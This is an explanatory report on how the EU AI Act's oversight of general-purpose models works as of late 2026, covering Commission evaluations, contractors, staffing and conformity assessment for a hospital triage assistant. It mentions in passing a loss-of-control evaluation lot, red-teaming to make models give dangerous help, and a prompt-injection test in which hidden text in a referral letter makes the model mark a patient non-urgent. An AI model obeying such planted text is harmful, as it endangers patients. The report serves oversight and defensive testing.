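In its Action Plan of July 2026, the European Commission acknowledged that most leading organisations that evaluate models before release are based outside the EU. OpenAI's pilots illustrate this. METR, Transluce and Goodfire are American, and Apollo is from London. Accenture has its legal seat in Dublin, but Faculty is a London firm, so the location of a headquarters is a poor guide to where the skills are.

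Public bodies abroad also started earlier. By May 2026 the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation had run more than 40 evaluations, some of them on unreleased models, according to The Decoder's *US government now has pre-release access to AI models*. It has agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI, and newer ones with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI that allow tests in classified environments. Companies also give it model versions with weaker safeguards.

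France's INESIA, which evaluates AI and its security, is the best-known national institute of its kind in the EU. The government set it up in January 2025 by linking four existing bodies, without creating a new legal entity. ANSSI is the national cybersecurity agency, and Inria is the national research institute for computing. LNE is a measurement and product-testing laboratory with experience of testing for industry, and PEReN is a small team of data scientists that works for regulators. Together they have most of the skills an external evaluator needs, apart from biology. But each member has its own work and its own superiors, so INESIA's total size is a poor guide to how many people could start evaluating a new model at short notice.

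France is also the only EU country with its own seat in the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science. The European Commission represents the others.

Several European groups outside government do related work. The Paris company Giskard runs Phare, a benchmark that tests models in more than one language for invented facts and other faults. Phare and COMPL-AI test models that customers can already use, so they need no special access. SaferAI, a French non-profit, rates how well AI companies manage risk, so it examines policies more than models. The consortium led by Capgemini, whose customer is the AI Office, is the closest to a commissioned EU evaluator.

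Evaluators need access to gain experience, but providers prefer to give access to experienced evaluators. Grants for computing time don't solve this problem. A European university group could start with open models and use that work to show it is qualified. It would learn most of the technical skills, but not what embedded evaluators learn about a company's internal controls.

### The planned EU evaluation capacity

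The Commission has promised a dedicated call to fund an EU evaluation capacity that must cover cybersecurity. *Commission presents EU Action Plan on Cybersecurity and Artificial Intelligence* (European Commission, 2026) gives 2027 as the year it should start work. The announcements don't include an opening date for the call, a budget or rules on who may apply.

The capacity would independently evaluate what models can do and how well providers' safeguards work, and providers could use the results in their own risk management. It would also give the AI Office early warning of new risks, including in biotechnology. A provider that needs an external evaluator under the Code could choose it instead of an American or British organisation.

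The European Commission says the capacity will not be a conformity assessment body. Under the AI Act, these bodies check high-risk systems, and a system that passes can go on sale. The Act has no equivalent certification for general-purpose models, so the capacity can supply evidence but can't approve a model. A provider that advertised a good result as EU approval would be misleading its customers.

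A publicly funded evaluator would not have to please a handful of companies to survive, as evaluators usually do. But the AI Office, which is part of the Commission, would be scoring the independence of an organisation that the Commission funds. Private evaluators could fairly object if that organisation received high scores by default. The AI Office could avoid this by having outside experts score it against the same published criteria.

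The eligibility rules will matter as much as the funding. The Commission accepted only companies under EU control in the Frontier AI Grand Challenge. Applying the same rule to evaluators would keep the expertise in the EU but exclude the organisations that have already worked inside the largest developers. The Commission could compromise by requiring an EU-controlled organisation to lead and allowing foreign partners to train its staff.

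How many people the capacity needs depends on the kind of evaluation it is meant to do. Suppose that providers release eight models a year that need external evaluation for all four compulsory risks, and that each evaluation takes four people 20 working days. That makes

$$8 \times 4 \times 4 \times 20 = 2{,}560$$

working days a year, or about 13 full-time staff at 200 days each. In practice releases come in clusters, so it would need more. Embedded work takes far more people. If five companies each hosted a team the size of Apollo's all year round in the three areas that GovAI recommends, namely monitoring of internal agents, limits on those agents, and model alignment, the total would be

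$$5 \times 3 \times 6 = 90$$

people, most of them working in California.

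## How the Commission examines a model itself

Under the Code of Practice, a provider picks the outsiders who test its model, but the Commission doesn't have to rely on their reports. Since 2 August 2026, it has had the power to test general-purpose models itself and to fine a provider that refuses access. *Article 92* of the AI Act, as amended in July 2026, sets the conditions. *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755*, which took effect on 10 August 2026, sets the procedure.

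In the hospital scenario, the provider set its critical tier at breaking into 30 of 100 practice networks, and its model broke into 22. Suppose that the provider added no safety margin, reported that the model was below the tier, and released it in the EU.

### From a first question to a test

The AI Office would start with a request for information under Article 91. According to Mondaq, the request is binding and must state its legal basis and purpose, the information required, the deadline, and the possible fines for a wrong or incomplete answer. In this case, the Office would ask for the complete logs, the settings and the reason for leaving out the margin. If the logs showed that the model ran out of tokens in 31 of its 78 failed runs, nobody could tell from them how many of those 31 would have succeeded with more tokens. Eight more successes would have put the model at the critical tier.

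Before demanding access, the AI Office may hold a *structured dialogue* with the provider about its internal testing and safeguards. In that dialogue, the provider could offer to repeat the 31 runs with a higher limit, which might end the case.

Otherwise the Office can decide to evaluate the model, after consulting the European Artificial Intelligence Board, in which the Member States are represented. The Board has no veto. Article 92 allows an evaluation on two grounds:

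- The Office may check whether the provider complies with the Act, if the information gathered under Article 91 is insufficient. This fits the hospital case.
- It may investigate systemic risks at EU level, in particular after a warning from the Commission's scientific panel. This ground covers only models with systemic risk, but the Office doesn't have to show that a request for information fell short.

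A company that builds on a model can also prompt a case by complaining to the AI Office. The maker of the eligibility software, for example, could complain that its model supplier had concealed known limitations. The housing office could not complain this way because it only uses the finished system. If the Commission opens proceedings after such a complaint, it must hear the company before closing them.

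### What access the Commission can demand

The Commission demands access through a formal decision, which must specify the technical means and the time limit. The regulation lists several kinds of access but doesn't define them, so the uses described below are plausible interpretations.

| Kind of access | Possible use in the hospital case |
|---|---|
| Programming interface (API) | Repeat the 100 attacks with more tokens and more attempts |
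| Internal access | Test versions and tools that customers never get |
| Source code | Check how the provider's harness counted a success |
| Model weights | Run the model on other computers, or retrain it to stop refusing |
| Hosting infrastructure | Confirm which version and which filters customers really get |
| Inspecting and changing the system's state during use | Pause an attack, alter the information the model is working from, and see what it does next |

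The list is open-ended. The Commission may ask for "all levels of access granted to employees of the provider", or more. On paper, this goes well beyond the embedded pilots that OpenAI agreed to in November. However, the access must suit the purpose of the evaluation, so the Commission would struggle to justify demanding the weights to check a summary of training data.

The decision can also set minimum technical requirements, such as how quickly the model must respond. This may sound like a detail, but a slow connection can block an evaluation as effectively as a refusal. Suppose the evaluators attack each of the 100 networks ten times and use two million tokens per attack, or two billion in all. If the provider limits them to 20,000 tokens a minute, they need

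$$\frac{2\times10^{9}}{2\times10^{4}} = 100{,}000\ \text{minutes},$$

or about 69 days. At a million tokens a minute they would finish in a day and a half.

The Commission may also require the provider to switch off any logging that could record the evaluators' work, to the extent needed to protect the integrity and confidentiality of the evaluation. A provider that kept the prompts could train its next model on them or learn to recognise the Commission's traffic. The evaluators can't easily confirm through an ordinary connection that logging is off, so they may need access to the hosting infrastructure. Switching off logging also weakens security, because the provider could no longer detect whether somebody had stolen the evaluators' credentials and was using an unfiltered model.

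### Who does the testing

The AI Office can test a model with its own staff, or the Commission can appoint independent experts to do it. The Commission may recruit these experts through a public call or an ordinary procurement procedure. It may also use a call to build a standing list and later pick experts from it without another selection. It can appoint members of the scientific panel directly, without a call.

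These experts fall under different criteria from the external evaluators whom providers hire. When judging an expert's independence, the Commission must consider whether the expert shares owners, managers, staff or resources with a provider. It must also consider the expert's contracts with the provider concerned, or any other provider, over at least the 12 months before the evaluation. Earlier appointments by the Commission are also a factor, presumably because an expert who depends on such work for income might be inclined to find what the Commission expects.

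The 12-month rule affects the most experienced evaluators. METR signed its pilot agreement with OpenAI on 16 November 2026. If the Commission wanted METR's help with an evaluation in June 2027, that agreement would fall within the 12 months, even if the model came from another company. The regulation requires the Commission to take such contracts into account but doesn't automatically exclude evaluators who have them. The AI Act, however, requires independence from any provider. Interpreting this strictly would exclude most people who have worked on the strongest models from the inside, while interpreting it leniently would give the provider an argument against the results.

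Providers can submit reasoned objections to an expert. The Commission may dismiss the expert if the objection "manifestly and unequivocally" proves that he or she doesn't meet the criteria. This clause refers to the wrong paragraph of the regulation. The Commission may also dismiss experts who lose their independence or fail to protect confidential information.

### Findings, reply and penalty

Suppose the evaluators repeat the 100 attacks with enough tokens, and the model breaks into 41 networks. The margin of error is about ten points, so even the low end of the range, 31, is above the threshold for the critical tier. If the model had broken into 35, the range would have been 26 to 44, and the provider could have argued that the result was due to chance. In either case, the Commission could object that the provider left out the safety margin.

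Before it imposes a fine, the Commission must send the provider its preliminary findings. The provider can then see every document the findings mention, with business secrets removed. Its outside lawyers, economists and technical experts may read other documents in the file without redactions, but may not pass on what they read. The provider normally can't see the Commission's internal documents. The regulation doesn't settle whether these include private test questions. If they do, the provider may have to contest a score without seeing the questions, and with logging switched off it would have no record of its own.

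The Commission must give the provider at least 21 days to reply in writing. The reply can be up to 50 pages long, which is nearly 40,000 words at the permitted 4,700 characters a page, and annexes containing only evidence don't count towards the limit, so length is unlikely to be a problem. A provider that wants to answer with a new test would need more than 21 days, because the Code suggests at least 20 business days, or about 28 calendar days, for most evaluations. It can ask for an extension if it gives reasons.

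Under Article 93 the Commission can then require the provider to comply with its duties, reduce the risk, or restrict the model's availability. The provider can also offer commitments that the Commission makes binding. In the hospital case, the provider might promise to give only vetted customers access to the model's hacking abilities.

Article 101 allows fines of up to €15 million or 3 per cent of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. The percentage is higher for companies with a turnover above €500 million, so a company with a turnover of €20 billion could be fined up to €600 million. A university consortium with hardly any turnover could in theory face the full €15 million, although the Act requires fines to be proportionate. Refusing access or giving false information can lead to a fine even if the model turns out to be harmless.

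The whole procedure could easily take more than half a year. The durations below are illustrative, apart from the minimum for the reply.

| Step | Weeks |
|---|---|
| Request for information and answer | 4 |
| Structured dialogue, if the Office holds one | 3 |
| Consulting the Board and demanding access | 3 |
| Setting up access | 2 |
| Evaluation | 4 |
| Writing the preliminary findings | 6 |
| Provider's reply | 3 |
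| Final decision | 6 |
| **Total** | **31** |

After 31 weeks the provider may well have released a successor, to which the findings would not automatically apply. In urgent cases the Commission can order interim measures before it opens proceedings, including keeping a model off the market. There must be a risk of serious damage, for instance to health or safety, and evidence that at first sight shows an infringement. The Commission must also learn of the danger in time, and the Code does not require approval before release.

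The Commission has five years from an infringement to impose a fine. Each request for information, request for access or invitation to a dialogue restarts this period, up to a limit of ten years. Court proceedings suspend it. A provider would therefore be wise to keep its evaluation logs for ten years. The Commission can also reopen a closed case, for example if the provider gave misleading information or the model's systemic risks change significantly.

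### The first requests for information

The AI Office appears to have taken only the first step so far. It sent its first formal requests in late August 2026. According to Mondaq, the requests on safety and security also covered the monitoring of models after release. The Commission has not named the recipients, but its executive vice-president for technology, Henna Virkkunen, reportedly confirmed that they included developers of some of the world's most advanced models.

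The other requests went to more than 30 companies that had not published summaries of their training data and had not taken part in informal talks with the Office. They must now supply the summaries and explain how they comply with EU copyright rules. A missing summary is the easiest breach to detect, because the law requires companies to publish one and the Office can prove the breach without a technical test.

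As of December 2026, the Commission does not appear to have published any findings or fines from these requests, and no Article 92 evaluation is publicly known. One could be under way, because Article 92 doesn't require the Commission to announce it. The tests by ENISA and the JRC are not Article 92 evaluations, because they rely on agreements with companies or on models that anyone can download.

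### The scientific panel and the Office's staff

*Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2025/454* (2025) set up a scientific panel of up to 60 independent experts to advise the AI Office and national authorities. They serve renewable two-year terms. All 60 seats were filled by June 2026, according to CAIS (2026), an American non-profit whose researcher Mantas Mazeika sits on the panel. The Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems' *Selected to serve on the EU AI Act Scientific Panel* names three more members and lists expertise that includes capability evaluation, cyberattacks and the security of providers.

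The Commission must appoint to the panel at least one and at most three citizens of each EU country and of Iceland, Liechtenstein and Norway, if suitable candidates apply. That can reserve 30 of the 60 seats. Citizens of these countries must hold at least 48 seats, leaving at most 12 for everyone else. The rule goes by citizenship, so an Estonian who works in California counts as Estonian.

The panel can send the AI Office a *qualified alert*, a formal warning about a model, if a majority of its members (31 of 60) agree. A member whom the Commission has put in charge of a task can also ask the Commission to request information from a provider, with the support of a third of the panel (20 members). The AI Office can refuse. Experts are paid for tasks that the Office requests, but the rules don't provide pay for alerts they prepare on their own initiative. The panel is therefore better suited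 to judging evidence than to watching the market.

Experts on the panel must not work for a provider, or have a contract with one that could compromise their independence. If the Commission appoints a member to test a model, it must check whether this would affect the member's other work for the panel and, if necessary, pass that work to someone else.

The Office's staff do the daily work. In June 2026 the AI Office had more than 140 employees, over 40 of them in its AI safety unit, according to Pisonero Hernández's *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission’s AI Office*. Most of the unit has a technical background, particularly in cybersecurity. The Office's structure also includes a lead scientific adviser, a post the Commission created to keep the work on models scientifically sound.

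By the earlier estimate, evaluating one model for all four compulsory risks takes 320 working days. At 200 days each, the unit's forty people have 8,000 days a year, enough for 25 models if they did nothing else. But they also have to read Model Reports, follow up on incidents, write guidance and supervise contractors. If a quarter of their time is left for testing, they can examine about six models a year, provided that they have the right skills. Expertise in cybersecurity, for example, is of little use in judging whether a model's advice on growing a virus is correct.

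### Six lots of outside help

The Commission has hired contractors to fill such gaps. The EU AI Act Newsletter's *AI Office Tender* puts the contract at €9.08 million, divided into six parts, or lots. The European Commission's tender notice, *Artificial Intelligence Act*, describes the work.

Five lots each cover one kind of risk and include broadly the same tasks:

- hold workshops with the AI Office that produce scenarios and thresholds for each risk;
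- build new tests that only the Commission can see, and fit existing public tests into the same framework;
- write a standard procedure and report template for assessing a model;
- carry out complex evaluations on request, such as *uplift studies*, which compare people who have a model's help with people who don't;
- brief the Office regularly on new models, methods and incidents.

The sixth lot supplies the common machinery. It covers software, support with cloud computing, and a method for running agent tests on different models.

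| Lot | Subject | Known contractors |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks | FAR.AI (lead), SecureBio, SaferAI; subcontractors GovAI, Nemesys Insights, EquiStamp |
| 2 | Cyberattacks | Apparently the consortium led by Capgemini |
| 3 | Loss of control | METR, EquiStamp, Epoch AI; lead not public |
| 4 | Harmful manipulation | FAR.AI as a subcontractor; lead not public |
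| 5 | Sociotechnical risks | Technopolis Group with TNO, Algorithm Audit, WIK-Consult and Spark |
| 6 | Software and methods for agent tests | No winner known |

In *FAR.AI Selected to Lead EU AI Act CBRN Risk Consortium* (2026), FAR.AI, a non-profit that researches AI safety, describes a three-year project in which its consortium will model threats, build benchmarks and try to get models to give dangerous help. The consortium relies on SecureBio (2026) for the biological tests. SecureBio had already won a similar contract from the US government. FAR.AI will also attack models' safeguards for the lot on manipulation.

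The Irish Times' *‘You should freak out’* (2026) named the contractors that won the loss-of-control contracts in late 2025. In the procurement records, the Commission says loss of control "may result in large-scale safety or security threats".

The consulting firm Technopolis Group began its work on sociotechnical risks, such as large-scale discrimination, in January 2026 and will finish at the end of 2028. Academics from Leiden and Oxford support the firm, which will design evaluations and a "technical compliance toolkit". Technopolis previously helped the AI Office prepare the Code of Practice.

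The tender notice does not list the winners. Capgemini's contract matches the second lot in subject and tasks, but the lead contractors for the third and fourth lots and the winner of the sixth do not appear to be public. The sixth matters most for the hospital case, because without working software for agent tests the Office could demand access to a model but have no quick way to use that access.

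The workshops could also reduce a weakness of the Code, which is that it lets each provider set its own critical tier. Once the Office has agreed its own thresholds with the contractors, it can tell whether a provider's choice of 30 networks out of 100 is strict or lenient.

### Whether the Office can do the job

After news of Anthropic's Mythos model, the Polish member of the European Parliament Piotr Müller asked how many officials worked on advanced models and whether the EU had the technical capacity to enforce its rules. Virkkunen answered with the staff numbers above and added that ENISA also supports the Commission's cybersecurity unit. She pointed out that from August 2026 providers would have to answer requests for information and, where necessary, give access to their models. Her figures show that the Office is more than a token unit, but not how many of the 40 have ever evaluated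 a leading model, which is the experience the hospital case would need.

Funding is also a concern. *Your AI safety org could get EU funding up to €9.08M*, an online post urging specialists to bid, lists €1.8 million for the first lot. Split among six organisations over three years, that averages €100,000 each per year, or roughly one salary. In October 2026 the British government promised its AI Security Institute an additional £120 million, according to The Straits Times' *Britain pledges more funding to guard against AI risks*. That is more than 13 times the value of the whole six-lot contract, even counting a pound as one euro. The comparison leaves out the Office's own salaries and the work of the JRC, but those are unlikely to close the gap.

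Another concern in the post was that the best-qualified organisations would not bid. At least some of them did, since the winners include METR and SecureBio. However, METR has worked with OpenAI, Anthropic and Amazon, which the Office supervises. These ties matter less for building tests than for judging a particular model, where the 12-month rule applies.

There is some evidence of evaluation skill inside the Commission. The Joint Research Centre's *New paper in Science* (2026) reports that its researchers and AI Office staff co-wrote a study of how evaluations can reveal risks without imposing an excessive burden. The Office will have to decide how much testing is enough each time it demands access, which is one of the harder questions in this field. But writing about evaluations takes different skills from running a thousand attacks on practice networks and reading the logs.

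The Office's legal powers give its defenders a better argument. The Office can compel companies to cooperate, while the British institute depends on their doing so voluntarily. *Looking ahead* (2025), a paper on cooperation between the two bodies, notes that the institute handles companies' confidential information and that the Office is a regulator. A company may tell the institute things that it would not volunteer to a body that can fine it. The Office can fine a company for withholding such information, but only if it knows what to ask for.

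That power also has limits. The Act's duties fall on providers that place a model on the EU market, so the Commission would have a weak case for demanding access to a model offered only in the United States, even though someone could use that model to attack a European hospital. For such models the Commission, like the British, has to negotiate access.

The Office could answer doubts about its capacity by running a complete trial evaluation of an open-weight model, which needs no one's permission. It could use the contractors' private tests, have a second team repeat the runs, and publish how many people and weeks the work took. The trial would show whether the tests, software and staff work together before the Office needs them in a dispute, though it would not test the provider's cooperation or the security of a closed model's weights.

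## Approving high-risk systems built on large models

Hospitals buy finished products, and a model is only one part of them. Suppose that a software company in Tallinn builds a triage assistant for emergency departments on another firm's general-purpose model. The assistant turns a nurse's spoken notes into text, fetches the patient's record, sends both to the model and suggests how soon a doctor should see the patient. If the software transcribes 96 per cent of the notes correctly and fetches the right record 97 per cent of the time, and the model judges 95 per cent of cases correctly when it has the right information, the assistant gets about

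$$0.96 \times 0.97 \times 0.95 \approx 0.88$$

of cases right, assuming that any one mistake spoils the suggestion. The model's provider could have hired the best external evaluators and still not know this figure.

The AI Act therefore places separate duties on the company that sells the system. Annex III lists emergency triage as a sensitive use. The assistant would almost certainly also count as a medical device that needs an outside assessment, which would make it high-risk under Annex I. The rules for the two lists start eight months apart, and the Omnibus doesn't expressly state which date applies to a system on both, so a cautious company would prepare for the earlier one, in December 2027.

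### What the model's provider hands over

The documentation that a model provider must give its customers may be only a few pages long, but Article 25 of the Act goes further. As amended by the European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), it requires the system's provider and the model's supplier to agree in writing on the information, technical access and other help that the system's provider needs to comply with the Act. Either side can now be fined up to €15 million or 3 per cent of turnover for breaking this rule. For the triage assistant, the agreement should at least cover known weaknesses with medical abbreviations and a chance to test each new version of the model before it replaces the old one.

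The rule exempts suppliers of free and open-source tools, but not suppliers of open general-purpose models. The law doesn't specify how a developer should sign agreements with everyone who downloads its model and builds a medical device on it. A standard agreement published with the model might be enough.

A hospital that uses an ordinary chatbot for triage becomes the provider of a high-risk system. The chatbot's maker must then share its technical documentation, disclose known limitations and give the hospital access for testing, unless it has clearly specified that the chatbot should not be turned into a high-risk system. One sentence in the terms of use could be enough, and most makers have good reason to include it.

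### What the system's provider must show

Article 15 requires a high-risk system to maintain its accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity throughout its life, and the provider must state the accuracy figures in the instructions for use. Article 9 requires the provider to test the system against measures and thresholds defined beforehand, so the Tallinn company must decide what counts as good enough before it sees the results.

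It also has to choose a sensible measure. If one patient in ten is urgent, a program that called every patient non-urgent would be right 90 per cent of the time. The company should therefore report the share of urgent patients that the assistant misses. A test on the records of 3,000 past patients would include about 300 urgent ones. If the assistant missed 1 per cent of urgent patients in the long run, its chance of missing none of the 300 would be

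$$0.99^{300} \approx 0.05,$$

so a perfect result would support a claim that the miss rate is below 1 per cent. Supporting a claim of one in a thousand would take about 30,000 records. If the assistant missed nine of the 300, or 3 per cent, a department with 5,000 urgent patients a year could expect about 150 dangerous suggestions.

To test robustness, the company can rewrite each note with typing errors, unusual abbreviations or a missing blood pressure, and count how often the suggested urgency changes. It also needs a fallback for when the model's supplier has an outage. For cybersecurity, it should test whether hidden text in a referral letter can make the model mark the patient as non-urgent. The Omnibus confirms that systems that meet the EU's Cyber Resilience Act also count as meeting the cybersecurity requirements of Article 15. Medical devices fall outside that act, so the Tallinn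 company can't rely on this.

Article 14 requires a design that lets people understand the system's limits, resist relying on it too much and overrule it. The effect of this oversight depends on how nurses behave. Suppose that the assistant misses 3 per cent of urgent patients, that a nurse working alone misses 4 per cent, and that their mistakes are independent. If the nurse judges every patient first and acts on the more urgent of the two opinions, only

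$$0.03 \times 0.04 = 0.0012,$$

or 0.12 per cent of urgent patients, slip through. A tired nurse who accepts every suggestion misses 3 per cent, 25 times as many. No test of the model alone can show which of these is closer to the truth. The company has to watch nurses use the assistant, preferably on a busy night.

### Who assesses the system before sale

The company also needs a *quality management system*, meaning written procedures for design, testing, data, monitoring and internal responsibilities. It then compiles the technical documentation, including the test results. Small companies can use a simplified documentation form, which assessors must accept.

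The next step is the conformity assessment, and who carries it out depends on the product. Some providers check their own systems, which is called *internal control*. Others need a *notified body*, an organisation that a national authority has approved to assess products.

| System | Assessment before sale | Supervision afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| Software that judges eligibility for housing support | Internal control | National authority, or the AI Office if one company makes both the system and its model |
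| Remote face recognition | Internal control if the provider has applied harmonised standards, otherwise a notified body | Same as for housing software, but national for systems that police forces provide |
| Toy with an AI safety component | The maker's own check if harmonised standards cover both the toy rules and the AI Act's requirements, otherwise a notified body | National authority |
| Triage assistant | Notified body, under medical-device law | National authority |

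For the triage assistant, medical-device law sets the procedure, and the notified body must include the AI Act's requirements in its assessment. Outside checks therefore protect a housing applicant less than a patient, even if both systems use the same model.

Before a notified body can do this work under the AI Act, its national authority must specify which kinds of system the body can assess, using a list of codes that the Omnibus added. The triage assistant would fall under the code for medical devices, AIP 0111, and the code for generative AI, AIH 0301. An assessor with long experience of software that finds tumours in scans may have the first code but not the second.

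The Omnibus lets bodies already approved under product laws assess AI systems for now, on certain conditions. They must apply for designation under the AI Act within 18 months, by late January 2028, about six months before the rules for AI in products take effect. If many bodies apply late, or few have experience with language models, companies could have to wait for an assessor in the summer of 2028.

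Once the assessment is complete, the company signs a declaration of conformity and puts the CE marking on the product, with the notified body's number next to it. The marking shows buyers that the provider takes responsibility for meeting EU law. The company must then monitor the assistant in use, following a plan included in the technical documentation. The Tallinn company could sensibly compare the assistant's suggestions with what doctors later found.

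### The missing standards for accuracy

Providers can prove more easily that they meet most of these requirements by following a harmonised standard. Under Article 40, a system that follows one is presumed to meet the requirements the standard covers, once the European Commission has published a reference to the standard in the EU's Official Journal. Before publishing the reference, the Commission reviews whether the standard accurately reflects the law.

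JTC 21, a joint committee of the European standards bodies CEN and CENELEC, is writing the standards. The Commission asked for them in May 2023 and wanted them by April 2025, a deadline later moved to August 2026, according to the Council of the EU's *Standards in support of AI Act* (2025). The request covers ten subjects, including risk management, data, human oversight, accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity.

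By December 2026 only one of the ten had a standard with legal effect. CEN-CENELEC's *EN 18286 in the Spotlight* (2026) announced that standard, which covers quality management, in July. Arthur Cox's *Horizon Scanner* (2026) explains that it gives a presumption of conformity with Article 17, and Digital Policy Alert's *CEN-CENELEC standard on quality management system for EU AI Act regulatory purposes* dates that effect to 14 October 2026. The standard fills a gap, because the two international standards that companies already use for quality and AI management don't cover the compliance strategy that Article 17 requires, as slides from the British standards body show (BSI, *EN 18286 and EU AI Act webinar*, 2026).

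Compliance with EN 18286 can show that the Tallinn company has a sound procedure for testing its assistant. The standard doesn't cover whether missing 3 per cent of urgent patients is acceptable, or how many records a test needs. Standards on accuracy and robustness should help determine the number of records, but they probably won't set an acceptable rate of missed patients, because the same text has to suit a triage assistant, a toy and a program that sorts job applications.

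According to the European Trade Union Confederation's *AI standardisation Inclusiveness Newsletter* (2025), the Commission has blamed the delay on a shortage of technical expertise. About 200 people registered for the committee's meeting in Copenhagen in November 2025, so the committee presumably has enough people but too few who know how to measure AI systems. The members also have to agree on methods that researchers still dispute.

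In October 2025 the standards bodies decided to speed up the work. CEN-CENELEC's *Update on CEN and CENELEC’s Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards* (2025) describes a small drafting group to finish six of the most delayed drafts, aiming to have the standards ready by the end of 2026. The law firm CMS reports that the plan also cuts the number of stages before publication, and that several committee members warned this could undermine consensus. Companies with staff to spare already have an advantage in such committees, and a smaller drafting group could increase it. On 27 November 2026 the EU's ombudswoman, who investigates complaints about EU institutions, asked the Commission to be more open about how these standards are made (European Ombudsman, *Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI*, 2026).

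The quality standard took legal effect 94 days after its adoption on 12 July. If the committee adopts the accuracy standard on the last day of 2026 and the Commission takes equally long, the standard will take legal effect in early April 2027. That would leave providers eight months before the Annex III rules apply. A 16-month delay, like the one from April 2025 to August 2026, would mean the standard took effect eight months after the rules apply.

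Standards are voluntary, so a company can prove compliance without them, but it then has to explain how its own methods meet the requirements. A toy maker without a complete set of standards also has to pay a notified body. Under Article 41, the Commission can write *common specifications*, which have a similar legal effect to standards. None were available when legislators passed the Omnibus. For now, the Tallinn company can use the medical-device standards it needs anyway, write its own test plan and ask its notified body early whether it agrees with the plan.

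Guidelines on combining the AI Act with product laws are due by 1 August 2027. By 2 August, the Commission must specify which of the Act's requirements it will relax for products whose own laws protect people equally well, so the company may be preparing some evidence it won't need. A template for the monitoring plan is due in September. All three are due four months or less before December 2027.

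### The public test sites

A company that wants an outsider to test its system before the formal assessment can go to a Testing and Experimentation Facility (TEF). Futurium's *Testing and Experimentation Facilities* describes four EU networks: TEF-Health, agrifoodTEF for farming and food, AI-MATTERS for manufacturing and CitCom.ai for cities. A fifth project, AI-EFFECT, covers energy. Enlit World's *Testing facilities and AI-EFFECT*, by the project's coordinator, describes AI-EFFECT's sites in Denmark, the Netherlands, Portugal and Germany, which work on problems such as congested power grids.

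The service that best suits the triage assistant comes from LNE, the French testing laboratory that also belongs to INESIA. In the TEF-Health catalogue, LNE offers to evaluate an AI system on a dataset that LNE creates or gets from a partner. It also checks the quality of the dataset and can test robustness. The work generally takes about two months, and the customer receives a full report. LNE presents the service as a way to meet the Act's accuracy requirements.

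The catalogue gives no price. At the €50 an hour assumed earlier for skilled work, two people working for two months would cost about €32,000. Somebody also has to decide the correct urgency for each record. If two doctors each spend three minutes on each of 3,000 records, they need 300 hours in total, which adds €30,000 at €100 an hour. A small company could afford about €60,000 once, but would struggle to pay it for every new version.

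Other TEF-Health services provide different kinds of evidence. Multitel, a Belgian research centre, reports the measurement uncertainty of its results but uses the customer's data, so a company could send only data on which its model performs well. A hospital group in Coimbra judges whether a model is suitable for clinical use. Sweden's Karolinska Institute validates models for medical images in four to six weeks. For farming, agrifoodTEF's *LE.IA Data* describes the same basic method as LNE's health service: list the factors that could affect performance, set criteria, run scenarios and find those where the product does badly.

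### Sandboxes, and what the reports count for

In a regulatory sandbox, the company and the authority that supervises it first agree on a plan. By 2 August 2027, each EU country must have at least one sandbox, alone or with other countries. The AI Office may set up its own for the systems it supervises and give small companies priority.

A sandbox can include tests in real conditions. Since the Omnibus, companies can also run these tests outside a sandbox for products such as medical devices, though the rules on clinical studies still apply. Testing in real conditions would let the Tallinn company observe nurses at work, which it can't do with old records.

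Reports from the two kinds of facility have different legal weight. When a company finishes testing in a sandbox, the authority writes an *exit report* on what was done and the results. Under Article 57, notified bodies and market surveillance authorities must take the report positively into account and use it to speed up the assessment to a reasonable extent. A company that follows the plan and the authority's guidance in good faith avoids fines under the Act, but must still pay for any harm it causes.

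The Act does not give a TEF report the status it gives a sandbox report. A TEF report is ordinary evidence, and a notified body can accept it, ask for more or repeat the test. Neither kind of report replaces the conformity assessment, but a careful LNE report on 3,000 independent records could still persuade an assessor more than a sandbox report on six nurses who favoured the system.

### Help for the authorities

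The TEFs and sandboxes mainly serve companies. The authorities that check products on sale need testers of their own, and Article 84 requires the Commission to designate one or more "Union AI testing support structures" for them. These would test systems at the request of the authorities or the Commission, develop new methods of analysis and give independent technical advice. Their purpose, according to the recital reproduced in Mishcon de Reya's *Article 84 Union AI Testing Support Structures*, is to support enforcement and strengthen the Member States' capacities.

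The article has applied since 2 August 2026, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 84*, but the Commission does not appear to have designated any structure. This does little harm while the high-risk rules are not in force, but it will matter once a small country's authority receives a complaint about the triage assistant and has no staff who have tested a language model. A designated laboratory could also test the assistant once and share the result with every country where hospitals use it.

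Since August 2026 the AI Office has been solely responsible for supervising some systems, chiefly those whose maker also makes the underlying model. It can inspect premises in the EU, appoint outside experts, fine companies, and order them to explain their systems and give it access to them. It can also charge a company for the cost of an investigation that finds a breach. A national authority that suspects such a system of breaching the rules can ask the Office to act, and the Office must reply within four months.

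The exceptions are wide. National authorities keep responsibility for AI in products covered by Annex I, in critical infrastructure and in the courts, and for certain systems that police, border authorities or banks provide. If a model maker sold its own triage assistant, the national authority for medical devices would supervise it, although the AI Office would know the model better. The Act partly makes up for this by letting national authorities ask the AI Office for information about a model that they need but can't get. The Office must supply what it considers relevant within 30 days.

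The Office is also responsible for the third-party assessments that some of the systems it supervises need before sale, and it must delegate them to notified bodies. This duty will rarely arise, because biometric systems are the only Annex III systems that can need such an assessment, and national authorities still supervise most AI systems in products. If a model maker built a hiring tool on its own model, it would assess the tool itself through internal control, and the Office would see the tool only after it reached the market.

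### When the model changes

All these procedures work best for a product that stays the same. The TEFs were planned before ChatGPT's release and started weeks after it, in January 2023. The Karolinska service, for instance, covers software that detects and outlines things in images, which the software's maker can keep unchanged for years. But suppliers of hosted language models often replace a version within a year or so.

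Under Article 43, a *substantial modification* requires a new conformity assessment. The term covers changes that the provider did not plan for in the original assessment and that affect the system's compliance or purpose. The Tallinn company can therefore describe future model updates and the tests each must pass in its technical documentation, and have the notified body assess that plan along with the first version. Updates that pass those tests would not normally need a new assessment.

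The tests have to be large enough to support the decision. Suppose that the old version missed nine of the 300 urgent patients, and that the new one catches two of those nine but misses eight others. It then misses 15 in all, and the miss rate rises from 3 to 5 per cent. If both versions were equally good, a split at least as uneven as eight to two would still occur about 11 per cent of the time, so the increase would not be statistically significant by conventional standards. The plan should instead require the company to show that the new version is no worse than the old one by more than a set margin. It should also require a doctor to review every newly missed patient.

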